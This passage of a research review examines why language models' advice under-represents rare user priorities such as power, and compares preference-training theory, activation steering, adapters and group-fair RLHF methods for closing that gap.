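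The same model expressed different opinions depending on which dataset it was trained on. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The models were largely copying their data. In WildChat, 72 per cent of the relevant examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 67 per cent were supportive. The developers of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, and the opinions were a by-product.

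Next, the researchers put the fine-tuned models through preference training. They used two popular preference datasets, one of them the Anthropic dataset that Obi and colleagues audited, and three training methods:

- **PPO** trains a reward model, then adjusts the chatbot to score well on it, with a penalty for moving far from the reference model.
- **DPO** skips the reward model and learns from the pairs directly, but still measures every change against the reference model.
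- **SimPO** drops the reference model and stops pushing once the preferred response is ahead by a set margin.

Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting changes as minimal. This fits most of their figures, though SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 27 percentage points in one case. They attribute the small changes to the data, because the chosen and rejected responses in a pair usually differed in length or tone and seldom in the position they took.

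### What happens to a rare response in preference training

Mathematical analysis suggests that preference training can make rare responses even rarer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows this for the standard method, which maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Suppose a model can answer the question about the sick father in only two ways. Response A puts the job first, and response B puts the father first. The reference model gives A with probability q, and training changes this to p. If the rewards are r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>, training looks for the p that maximises

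$$p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B - \beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

The part in brackets measures how far the model has moved, and β sets how heavily that counts. At the maximum, a tiny change in p makes no difference to the total, so the slope is zero. Solving for that point gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

Each fraction is the odds of A, meaning the probability of A divided by the probability of B. Reward models usually rest on the assumption that if a share s of raters prefers A, then s/(1−s) equals e to the power r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>. When β is 1, we can therefore write

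$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The trained probability of a response is proportional to its reference probability times the share of raters who prefer it. Suppose the reference model gives the job-first response (A) 10 per cent of the time and the alternative (B) 90 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of raters prefer A. The products are 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for A and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for B. The trained model therefore gives A 0.04/0.58, or about 7 per cent, of the time, although 40 per cent of raters prefer it.

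The outcome also depends on the penalty. The table applies the formula to a response that starts at 10 per cent.

| Raters who prefer the rare response | Strong penalty (β = 1) | Weak penalty (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 14% | 86% |

A strong penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, so an uncommon response stays uncommon even if most raters prefer it. If the penalty is weak, the model mostly follows the majority's preference. A response that is rare in the reference model and preferred by a minority of raters therefore stays rare in both cases.

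In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model never gives a particular response, so no preference for that response, however strong, can make the trained model give it. They generated pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B and found that the model often gave one response an almost infinitely higher probability than the other. Length could explain much of this difference. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a longer response is usually far less likely, whatever values it expresses. The finding therefore doesn't show that some values had a probability near zero.

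The derivation assumes that there are two responses, that the rewards reflect raters' preferences perfectly, and that training reaches the exact optimum. It also applies to one prompt at a time. If the user adds that success matters most, the prompt changes, and the new one has its own reference probability and preferred response. The result could therefore explain why a model seldom puts the job first by default, but it doesn't show that the model will fail to do so when asked.

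### Why one reward can't serve two groups

Even a perfect summary of all the raters' choices can misrepresent a minority of raters. Suppose 80 per cent of the ratings come from a group in which nine out of ten people prefer the father-first answer, and 20 per cent come from a group in which nine out of ten prefer the job-first answer. Then 74 per cent of the ratings favour the father-first answer (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A reward model trained on the pooled ratings learns that figure, which is somewhat too low for the majority (90 per cent) and far too high for the minority (10 per cent). Collecting more ratings in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

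Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn this into a general result. For any group u whose preferences differ enough from everyone else's, they prove that

$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

The left side is the distance between the pooled reward model's settings and those that would suit the group. On the right, η<sub>u</sub> is the group's share of the ratings, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is a limit on the size of the numbers that describe a response. A second theorem shows that a chatbot trained on the pooled reward serves the group worse than one trained for that group.

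The bound grows as the group gets smaller, but it only doubles as the group's share of the ratings falls from half to almost none. The distinctiveness of the group's preferences can matter more, since the bound falls to zero as those preferences get closer to everyone else's. The bound is only a minimum, though, and a small group could do much worse.

The researchers also tested this by using GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences. They trained a single reward model on the pooled choices and varied how many raters came from each group.

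| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage appeared as soon as one group outnumbered the other. When the majority was twice the size of the minority, the reward model already predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than chance.

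"Rare" here means that few raters hold the preference, not that it ranks low in the default profile. The theorem applies only to a reward model that gets no information about whose preferences it should represent. Standard preference training doesn't supply user profiles, so the theorem applies there. Ghate and colleagues gave reward models a user's profile along with the responses, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a model serving everyone.

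### Reconciling the theory with Value Drifts

According to the formula, raters' preferences reshape a model, but Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training usually changed little. The middle row of the first table explains most of this discrepancy. If a position appears equally often in the chosen and rejected responses, its preference odds are 1, and multiplying by 1 leaves the model where fine-tuning put it.

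If this explanation is right, preference training should change opinions when the two responses in a pair take different positions. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues used another model to write a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They always marked the same side as preferred.

The results depended on the method and the starting point. The fine-tuned Llama model already leaned toward supporting immigration, and DPO raised support by 53 percentage points when support was the preferred side. When opposition was the preferred side, DPO moved the model toward it, but not far enough to make it the model's main position. SimPO made smaller changes. PPO changed support by at most 2 points in either direction, though it moved the model further when the penalty was weakened, as the formula predicts.

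The formula doesn't predict everything they found. If one side wins every comparison, the optimum is to adopt that side almost completely, however rare it was at the start. The partial shift under DPO probably means training stopped before the optimum. They also report that a larger β let DPO move the model further, the opposite of what the formula implies. This may be because β also scales each DPO update, which matters when training is short.

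The starting point matters in both theory and experiment, but they differ on exactly how. The DPO result is still the most direct evidence that a position with a low starting probability is harder to train into a model. But it comes from small models and political topics, and it doesn't show that the position is harder to request in a prompt.

### Are finished models less flexible?

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gives the detailed evidence for the finding in Sorensen's dissertation that instruction tuning makes models less flexible. The study compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen model. In a typical task, the model received a description and a few examples, such as one person's answers to earlier survey questions, and had to predict the next answer.

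When the examples should have changed a model's expectations about a person or source, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. On general tests of knowledge and ability, with examples supplied in the same way, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The tuned models could therefore still use examples for other tasks.

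Tuning only slightly reduced accuracy in predicting the answers of individual World Values Survey respondents, by 1.7 percentage points for Gemma, 0.5 for Qwen and 2.2 for Llama. It had a larger effect on confidence, which researchers measure with a loss score that is high when a model gives the real answer a low probability. The score rose from 1.50 to 4.10 for Gemma and from 1.74 to 4.35 for Qwen, but only from 1.57 to 1.76 for Llama. The tuned Gemma and Qwen models were often nearly certain of the wrong answer.

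Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create expectations too strong for examples to override, that the models may have had too much practice on tasks with one right answer, or that they may be overfitted to particular benchmarks. They leave these hypotheses for later work. The comparison can't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of preference training, because the tuned models had gone through all of their developers' post-training. It also doesn't compare rare priorities with common ones. Predicting someone's answers from examples is different from following a stated request, which instruction-tuned models do much better.

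### Could a low starting point resist steering?

If a request multiplies the odds of a response by a fixed amount, a response that starts out very unlikely will usually remain unlikely. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of putting power first in its advice and a 30 per cent chance of putting tradition first. Suppose also that a request for either value multiplies the odds of the model putting it first by 20.

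For power, the odds go from 1/99 to 20/99, so the probability rises to 17 per cent. For tradition, they go from 3/7 to 60/7, so the probability rises to 90 per cent. The two requests were equally strong, but the first raised the probability by 16 percentage points and the second by 60. To reach 90 per cent, the request for power would have to multiply the odds by almost 900.

The same arithmetic shows how preference training could make steering harder. The job-first response started at 10 per cent, and a request that multiplied its odds by twenty would have raised it to 69 per cent. After preference training, the same request would raise it to only 60 per cent with the strong penalty and 4 per cent with the weak penalty.

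These numbers are an illustration, not an established mechanism. The best support comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They propose that

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where p is the probability that the model behaves like a given persona. The starting log odds are b, m is the strength of activation steering, and N is the number of examples of the persona in the prompt. The researchers estimate a, b, γ and α from the model's behaviour. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so this is the illustration in another form.

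They tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with yes-or-no questions about personas that the model disfavours, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. For steering strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions correlated with the model's actual answers at 0.98. As examples accumulated, the model's answers changed slowly at first and then quickly, and the formula also predicted how many examples it took to pass 50 per cent. A persona with a low starting point therefore took more examples to reach, but the model could still reach it.

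Agreeing with a narcissist's statements is much simpler than giving advice that weighs several values. The formula also covers only two alternatives, and it fits average behaviour better than individual answers. Bigelow and colleagues found that it breaks down when steering is very strong, and that steering had no clear effect on at least one other model. Most importantly, the formula doesn't guarantee that requests for different values multiply the odds by the same amount. "Put power first" might change the odds more or less than "put kindness first" does.

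The evidence on values is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen and Llama models were harder to steer away from the value they preferred, as the illustration would suggest. But in Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' experiment, a supporting role raised power much more than benevolence, and in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's test, people who put dominance first gained more from steering than people who put nature first. These results are scores and correlations, not probabilities, so they don't disprove the idea, but they do show that a low start doesn't always mean a small gain. A strong enough request can also overcome a low start. For example, multiplying the odds by 2,000 would raise a probability of 1 per cent to 95 per cent. This might be why telling a model to follow one supreme principle works so well.

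### How models represent values

Training might also change how a model represents values internally. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the directions used in activation steering are arranged like the values in the Schwartz circle. If they are, the directions for achievement and power should be similar, and those for achievement and benevolence should oppose each other.

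They built about 26,000 questions covering 20 values, each with one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral toward it. They used these to calculate a direction for each value, then correlated the similarity of each pair of directions with how close the two values are on the circle.

The best method for finding directions reached 0.51 in the pretrained version of Qwen3.5-9B and 0.33 in the instruction-tuned version. The simplest method, which subtracts one set of average activations from another, fell from 0.46 to 0.24. Scores fell with every method tested, but the comparison involves only this one pair of models.

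It's not clear that a weaker circle makes any value harder to reach. Some methods find a direction by adjusting it until the model picks the desired answers. These directions barely matched the circle, yet they raised the chosen value about as well as directions from other methods. But directions that matched the circle better raised neighbouring values and lowered opposing ones more consistently.

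If instruction tuning weakens the links between values, Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method might match a person's whole value profile less reliably, because it relies on neighbouring values shifting along with the ones it targets. Abootorabi and colleagues tested these side effects on pretrained models, so nobody has checked whether they weaken after tuning.

A related question is whether a model expresses a value in the same way on request as it does unprompted. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collected answers to real user questions, some with no special instruction and some with a prompt such as "You value Stimulation". For each value, they calculated one direction from the unprompted answers and another from the prompted ones.

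The two directions partly overlap, and the shared part follows the Schwartz circle reasonably well. The prompted direction was also better for steering. On an English values questionnaire with a six-point scale, it raised the chosen value's average score by 2.44 points in the main model, compared with 1.86 for the unprompted direction.

The researchers then removed from each direction whatever it had in common with the other. The remainder of the unprompted direction raised scores by only 0.23 points, while the remainder of the prompted direction raised them by 1.31. The prompted remainder was similar across all ten values, and adding it also made the model better at following some unrelated instructions, such as using the right grammatical gender in a translation. It looks more like a general tendency to follow instructions than anything specific to a value.

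Instruction tuning could make an ambitious user's priorities less likely to appear unprompted while making the model better at adopting them on request. That would fit the finding that large models rank power near the bottom by default but can put it first when told to.

Prompted answers may be cruder, though, because repeating the name of a value is easier than reasoning from it. Steering toward achievement with the prompted direction often produced words such as "achievement", "growth" and "goals", whereas the unprompted direction produced words such as "work" and "project". Han and colleagues didn't vary the training or focus on disfavoured values, so their results don't show whether power relies more on this extra component than benevolence does.

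### Which causes have evidence behind them?

The table sorts the proposed causes by type of support. "Demonstrated" means researchers changed the cause and saw the effect, and "derived" means the effect follows mathematically from stated assumptions.

| Proposed cause | Status | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward model inherits a lean from its starting model | Demonstrated | Starting model | Scores for one-word answers |
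| Fine-tuning data set a model's opinions | Demonstrated | Fine-tuning dataset | Positions on 11 topics |
| Preference training changes opinions little when paired responses take similar positions | Demonstrated in small models | Preference data and method | Positions on 11 topics |
| Preference training makes rare responses rarer when a minority of raters prefers them | Derived | Nothing; the result is mathematical | Probability of a response |
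| A single reward fits a small, distinctive group badly | Derived, with support from simulated raters | Relative size of the groups | Accuracy of the reward model |
| Instruction tuning creates expectations that are hard to override | Conjectured | Pretrained or tuned version | Predictions of people's answers |
| A low starting probability makes a value hard to steer toward | Conjectured | Steering strength and number of examples | Agreement with a persona's statements |
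| Instruction tuning weakens the links between values and so makes profiles harder to reach | Conjectured; the weaker links appeared in one pair of models | Pretrained or tuned version | Similarity of value directions |

None of the studies in the last column measured how closely advice matched a person's value profile, so it is not yet known whether any of these causes contributes to the gap that Poole and Jahanbakhsh found. Even the demonstrated causes might contribute very little.

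Small open models would be enough to test this. Researchers could fine-tune one pretrained model on several datasets that differ only in how often the advice puts achievement first, then steer each version toward the same set of profiles. If fine-tuning causes the gap, the gap should shrink as achievement-first advice becomes more common in the data. Repeating the experiment with and without preference training, and with different penalties, would show how much that stage adds to the gap.

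## Which methods bring a model closer to a rare profile?

In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's test, people with rare priorities benefited most from methods that combined a prompt naming the user's relevant values with a change inside the model. Giving the model the user's full value profile helped people with common priorities slightly more.

The table averages the published scores to show the gap under each method. The gap is the mean rank correlation for people who put benevolence or universalism first, minus the mean for people who put achievement or power first. "Rare" here means low in the default profile.

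| What the model received | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Activation steering alone | 0.20 | 0.16 | |
| Adapters alone | 0.16 | 0.18 | |
| Targeted prompt and activation steering | 0.14 | 0.13 | |
| Targeted prompt and adapters | 0.13 | 0.11 | |

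Every method raised both groups' scores, so if the gap stayed the same, the method raised them by the same amount. The rare group has only 24 people and the common group 40, so differences of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

### Naming two values in the prompt

To build the targeted prompt, the system multiplies the user's centred score for each value by the value's relevance rating for the question. The two values with the highest products become the targets. The prompt defines them, states that the user strongly values them, and instructs the model to follow them without naming them. It also lists up to two relevant values that the user scores below their own average, and instructs the model to rank the targets above these. If no value is relevant, as with a purely factual question, the system doesn't steer the model.

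The full-profile prompt instead sorts all 19 values into five bands, from "strongly prioritize" to "much lower priority", and the model has to work out which values the question involves. The bands also discard information, because all values that score within half a point of the person's average go into the same band, in random order. For someone with a flat profile, that band could contain nearly all 19 values, whereas the targeted prompt still picks out that person's top two.

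Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute the targeted prompt's advantage to its focus on relevant values and its contrast between high and low priorities. The contrast seems to matter more. Without the list of lower priorities, the targeted prompt's average rank correlation on Llama was 0.295, almost the same as the full profile's 0.292. The two figures come from slightly different sets of responses, but naming two relevant values seems to help little unless the prompt also lists the values they should outrank. The full profile also includes low priorities, but it doesn't set them directly against the high ones.

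This could explain why replacing the full profile with the targeted prompt helped people with rare priorities most. Their average rose by 0.11 on Llama and 0.18 on Qwen, compared with 0.06 and 0.10 for people with common priorities. A model that favours benevolence by default needs to be told when to rank it lower. This explanation is a guess, because the published results of removing the list don't separate the two groups.

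The method depends heavily on the relevance ratings. Suppose Clara, who puts power first, asks about the job and her sick father, and the system rates power as irrelevant. Its product is then 0, so the system won't steer toward power however much she values it. A model that readily connects the question with family duty but not with authority would make this mistake more often for users like her. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that the same question can raise different values for different people and suggest personalising the relevance ratings.

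The prompt also describes every target as "strongly" valued. That suits someone whose top value is far above the rest, but it exaggerates the priorities of someone with a flat profile.

### Picking the best of several answers

Another light method leaves the model unchanged and chooses among several of its answers. Adams and colleagues, who test combinations of moral attributes, do this with few-shot comparative regression. The prompt includes a few examples with known scores (the "few shots"), and the model scores all the candidate answers side by side on each attribute. A program then picks the candidate whose scores are closest to those requested.

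Suppose Clara's target is 5 for power and 2 for benevolence, and three candidate answers score (2, 5), (4, 3) and (6, 4) on those values. Their distances from her target are 4.2, 1.4 and 2.2, so the program picks the second. Choosing the answer with the highest power score would have picked the third, which exceeds her target on both values. The scores don't depend on who is asking, so the same scored answers can serve users with opposite priorities.

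Selection fails when none of the candidates is suitable, which is most likely for a rare priority. If a model puts power first in 1 per cent of its answers, a set of four contains such an answer about 4 per cent of the time, and even a set of 100 lacks one 37 per cent of the time. Two remedies are available:

- **Ask for variety.** In Zhang, Milli and colleagues' experiment, asking for responses that represent diverse values made traditional ones much more common.
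- **Steer first, then select.** If a prompt raised the chance of a power-first answer from 1 to 17 per cent, a set of ten would contain at least one 84 per cent of the time.

Adams and colleagues found that their method beat the alternatives they tried, but an average over all combinations can't show whether rare ones gained more than common ones.

### Adding a value direction

Activation steering needs a direction for each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh calculate these directions from scenarios, each with two short, opposing answers. To find the direction for achievement, they take the scenarios in which exactly one answer strongly expresses achievement, run the model on both answers, and subtract one answer's activations from the other's. They then use principal component analysis to find the main direction along which these differences vary at each layer.

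As the model writes, the system changes its activations h to

$$h + \alpha\,(v_1 + v_2)$$

where v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub> are the directions for the two target values and α is the strength. The other answer in each scenario usually argues for a competing value, so the achievement direction probably also pushes the model away from values such as benevolence.

The researchers used a steering strength of 1 for every value. A uniform strength can't compensate for different starting points, and on Llama, activation steering alone raised both groups' scores by 0.19.

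They used only two directions at a time because adding more weakened the effect of each and risked making the text less coherent. Geometry could explain both problems. If the directions for achievement and benevolence each have length 1 and point partly in opposite ways, with a cosine of −0.5, adding both moves the activations only 0.5 along each. A model steered to match someone who puts both values first then gets half the intended push toward either. Unrelated directions don't cancel, but adding four of them moves the activations twice as far as adding one, which may produce activations unlike any the model encountered in training.

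### Steering toward one value at a time

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by writing a separate draft for each value. Its pool of 31 values includes the ten Schwartz values, moral theories such as utilitarianism and Ubuntu (a southern African ethic of shared humanity), and four values that Western research tends to neglect: face, karma, honour and spirituality.

A small model first scores how strongly the question implies each value, and the system keeps the top six. A Llama model then writes six short comments, each steered toward one of these values. If the user has requested a particular value, the system passes the comment that best matches it to another model, which uses it to write the final answer. That final model needs no internal changes, so it can be a commercial chatbot.

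Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of steering. One uses principal component analysis, and another simply subtracts the average activations for texts that oppose a value from the average for texts that express it. The third, which generally worked best, trains a probe to estimate from the activations how likely it is that the text expresses the value. It then applies the smallest push that raises this estimate to a set threshold, P<sub>0</sub>. If w is the probe's list of weights and b is its constant, the push needed at one layer is

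$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - (w\cdot h + b)}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

whenever the estimate is below the threshold. The part in brackets is the current log odds that the value is present, so the push is larger when the value is further from being expressed.

Suppose the threshold is 90 per cent, which is 2.2 in log odds, and w has length 1. If benevolence is at 1.2, it needs a push of 1, while power at −2.8 needs a push of 5. A push that adjusts this way could help missing values more than Poole and Jahanbakhsh's fixed push does. But reaching the threshold only means that the probe detects the value, and the advice might still prioritize something else.

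A steering direction has no effect if the system never selects its value. If the system picked six of the 31 values at random, it would select each one for 19 per cent of questions. In the tests where users requested a value, it selected harmfulness for 65 per cent of questions and power for 24 per cent, but karma for only 11 per cent, honour for 3 per cent, spirituality for 1 per cent, and face and Ubuntu for less than 1 per cent each.

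Some of this neglect is probably appropriate, since these values may be relevant to few of the questions. But a patient who wants to hide a diagnosis from relatives may be trying to save face without saying so. If someone asks for an answer that puts honour first and honour isn't among the six, the system has to use a comment steered toward another value.

The selection step helped only a little with requested values. In the healthcare test, accuracy averaged over six models was 51.1 per cent with selected values, 50.4 per cent when the system always used the ten Schwartz values, and 48.3 per cent with six random values. On a more general set of questions, a system that prompts a model to play different roles did about as well as VISPA (37.7 per cent compared with 37.3 per cent). These averages combine all the requested values, so they don't show whether stronger pushes helped the rare ones.

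### Steering by pairs of values

A direction for power alone doesn't specify which values power should outrank, so Che and Wu (2026) build directions for pairs of values in *Constitutional Value Potentials*. Their ten values, such as honesty, privacy and helpfulness, concern an assistant's conduct, so the results may not carry over to Schwartz values.

For each pair of values, the researchers wrote requests that set the two against each other, such as a request for a glowing review of a café the user has never visited. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each value. They then found the direction in the activations that best predicted the difference between the two scores.

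They also tested whether the directions for different pairs share a simple structure. The model's leaning toward value i over value j is

$$m_{ij} = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)\cdot A h$$

where A picks out a few shared directions in the activations h, and λ<sub>i</sub> is the position of value i along them. In the simplest version there is one shared direction, so each value has a single number. Suppose privacy is at 0.5, honesty at 0.2 and helpfulness at −0.4. The researchers could work out these positions by comparing privacy and honesty with helpfulness, then calculate a direction for privacy over honesty (0.3) without ever comparing those two.

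The 19 Schwartz values form 171 pairs, but 18 well-chosen pairs would be enough to link them all, which could save a lot of work.

To test the calculated directions, Che and Wu steered Qwen2.5-7B toward each side of eight pairs. This changed the difference between the judge's two scores by an average of 42.8 points, on a scale from −100 to 100. Directions fitted to the pair itself changed it by 59.0 points, and random directions changed it by 3.2.

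A large change from steering doesn't necessarily put the requested value first. With directions fitted to each pair, steering toward fairness rather than away from it made a difference of 18 points. But the model favoured helpfulness by 43 points by default, so fairness would have stayed behind even if all 18 points had been a gain from the default. The same is true of honesty and transparency when they compete with helpfulness. Privacy started further behind, 71.5 points below autonomy, but had the largest change (85.7 points). Across the ten pairs, how far behind a value started had no clear relationship to how much steering moved it.

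Values that appear in few comparisons are most at risk of being ordered wrongly relative to other values. In the original ten pairs, privacy and fairness were each compared with only one other value, and the calculated directions put honesty and fairness on the wrong side of privacy. For honesty and privacy in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the order was wrong in 88 per cent of recalculations on resampled requests. Steering with such a direction would push the model away from the requested value. Adding six more pairs helped.

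The shared direction mainly separated helpfulness and autonomy from protective values such as privacy, and was much worse at separating protective values from each other. Schwartz values would probably need at least two shared directions, because they are arranged in a circle, which has two dimensions.

### Training an adapter for each value

Poole and Jahanbakhsh train their adapters with DPO on longer versions of the answers used for activation steering, because training on the short ones produced brief advice that ignored trade-offs. When the system selects two values, it adds the effects of their adapters. Opposing values might partly cancel out, as with activation steering.

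The adapters alone narrowed the gap on Llama but slightly widened it on Qwen. Combining them with the targeted prompt produced the smallest gap on Llama and matched the prompt alone on Qwen.

The combination may work partly because the achievement adapter makes achievement more prominent in general, while the prompt also tells the model which values matter less to this user.

Another possible reason is the arithmetic of odds. In the earlier example, multiplying the odds by 20 raised the chance of putting power first from 1 to 17 per cent and the chance of putting tradition first from 30 to 90 per cent. A second push of the same size raises them to 80 and 99 per cent, adding 63 percentage points for power but only about 10 for tradition. When a rare value's chance is still low after the first push, the second can add much more to it.

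The Llama results roughly fit this pattern. Adding the adapters to the targeted prompt raised the average rank correlation by 0.18 for people with rare priorities and by 0.13 for people with common ones. Activation steering raised it by 0.13 and 0.09, respectively. On Qwen, however, the adapters added 0.06 for both groups, and activation steering added almost nothing for either. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that Qwen has less to gain because it already follows the prompt well. Rank correlations aren't probabilities, so the arithmetic is only a possible explanation.

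### Protecting small groups during preference training

The most intensive methods change preference training itself, where a "rare" preference is one that few raters hold. These methods produce one model for everyone, so they are designed to make the model fair between groups rather than to fit its advice to one person.

Chakraborty and colleagues, who proved that a single reward model can't represent groups with very different preferences, propose an alternative called MaxMin-RLHF:

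1. Start with several reward models, one for each expected group of raters.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own raters' choices, then repeat the last two steps until the groups stop changing.
4. Estimate how well the chatbot currently scores with each group, train it to do better for the group with the lowest score, and repeat.

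In symbols, the last step looks for the chatbot π that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x,y)\right] - \beta\,D(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where r<sub>u</sub> is the reward model for group u, x is a prompt, y is the chatbot's response, and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this using GPT-4 to simulate both the raters and the final judges. The reward models sorted all the simulated raters correctly after four rounds. The next table shows how often each group preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, averaged over three pairs of groups. "Minority" means the group that was smaller whenever the sizes differed.

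| Training method | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, groups of equal size | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward model, majority ten times larger | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

This method helped the neglected group more than the other one. The size of the benefit is less certain because the researchers seem to have trained MaxMin-RLHF on groups of equal size. If so, the first row is the fair baseline, and compared with it, the minority gained about 4 points and the majority about 1. The test also used only 50 questions.

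The method can also misidentify which group is worst off. A reward model learns only how much better one response is than another, so adding five points to all of one group's scores would leave the model's predictions unchanged but could make that group look better off. The groups' scores therefore need a common scale.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested what happens when the minority really is small. A separate reward model for a group that supplies 1 per cent of the ratings has very little to learn from. Their solution is to split each reward model into two parts:

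$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

Here θ<sub>u</sub> is the full set of numbers in the reward model for group u. Everyone's ratings help determine B, which represents qualities that any rater might care about, such as brevity or correctness. The short list w<sub>u</sub> gives the weight group u places on each quality, so a small group's ratings only have to determine these few weights. The chatbot is still trained for the worst-off group, as in MaxMin-RLHF.

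The researchers simulated two tasks. In the first, the model continued film reviews. The majority wanted them short, while the minority wanted them positive and fairly short. In the second, the model solved maths problems. Both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted elaborate explanations. The table shows how well the trained models satisfied the minority. The last row is for a model trained with the groups' true preferences.

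| Minority's share of raters | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| 15% | | | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| True preferences known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

On the reviews, SharedRep did better than MaxMin at every minority share. As the minority shrank from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, SharedRep's score fell by about 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for MaxMin. On the maths problems, SharedRep did better only when the minority made up 10 per cent or less.

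The maths scores are also erratic. MaxMin did better with a minority of 1 per cent than with one of 5 or 10 per cent, and SharedRep scored best at 1 per cent. A shortage of ratings can't explain either result, so repeated training runs probably vary by more than the small published margins of error. The table covers only the minority, so it doesn't show whether improving the minority's scores lowered the majority's.

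Mukherjee and colleagues also derive a limit on the error in each group's reward model. The limit shrinks as the total number of ratings grows, regardless of the group's size. This seems too optimistic for very small groups, because only a group's own ratings can determine its weights. If a group supplied no ratings, its weights would be undetermined.

The method also relies on the groups having something in common, and in both tasks they shared a preference for either brevity or correct answers. People who put power first may share much less with other raters when judging advice about a sick father. If hardly anyone else's choices depend on how much power an answer offers, the shared part of the model may not represent power well.

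Even a perfect version of either method would only produce a compromise. Suppose a model can answer the job question in two ways, and each group's reward is the probability of getting the answer it prefers. If we ignore the penalty, the worst-off group does best when each answer appears half the time, however small one of the groups is, so Clara would still get the answer she doesn't prefer in half of her conversations.

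The compromise could still make steering easier. In the earlier example of ordinary preference training, the job-first answer ended up at 7 per cent, and a request that multiplied its odds by 20 raised it to 60 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, the same request would raise it to 95 per cent. None of these studies tested this, which would require training a model with one of these methods, steering it toward both rare and common profiles, and comparing its fidelity with that of an ordinarily trained model.

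## What does steering toward rare values cost in helpfulness?

Steering usually lowers the score that a judge model gives a response's reasoning, and advice steered toward the user's own interests gets the lowest scores. The drop was much smaller when people rated some of the same responses, so part of it seems to come from the judge rather than the advice. Steered models also tend to do slightly worse on general tests of knowledge and maths, but it isn't clear whether this decline is larger for rare values, meaning those that are low in the default profile.

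### Helpful in what sense?

Researchers who measure how much steering harms a model's performance usually check whether a response's reasoning is sound, whether the text is fluent, or whether the model still answers unrelated questions correctly. For someone asking for advice, it matters more whether the response is useful to them, and steering can make a response more useful to that person while lowering its general rating.

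Suppose Clara, who puts power first and benevolence last, asks about the job and her sick father. A typical rater might give 4.5 out of 5 to an answer that puts the father first and 3.5 to one that plans around the job, while Clara would rate them the other way round. Steering the model from the first answer to the second lowers the typical rating by a point but makes the advice more useful to her. The lower rating means the advice is less helpful to her only if it comes from a flaw she would also mind, such as advice that contradicts itself.

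Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not ask users whether the responses reflected their values, because they expected people to confuse how well a response did so with other qualities of the text. Their figures therefore measure the loss in reasoning ability but not how useful the responses were to users.

### The cost in reasoning

GPT-4o rated the logic of each response from 1 to 5, where 3 is adequate and 4 is strong. A good response draws its reasons from the scenario, deals with the main trade-off and gives a recommendation that follows from those reasons. GPT-4o was instructed not to reward advice for being kind, cautious or conventional.

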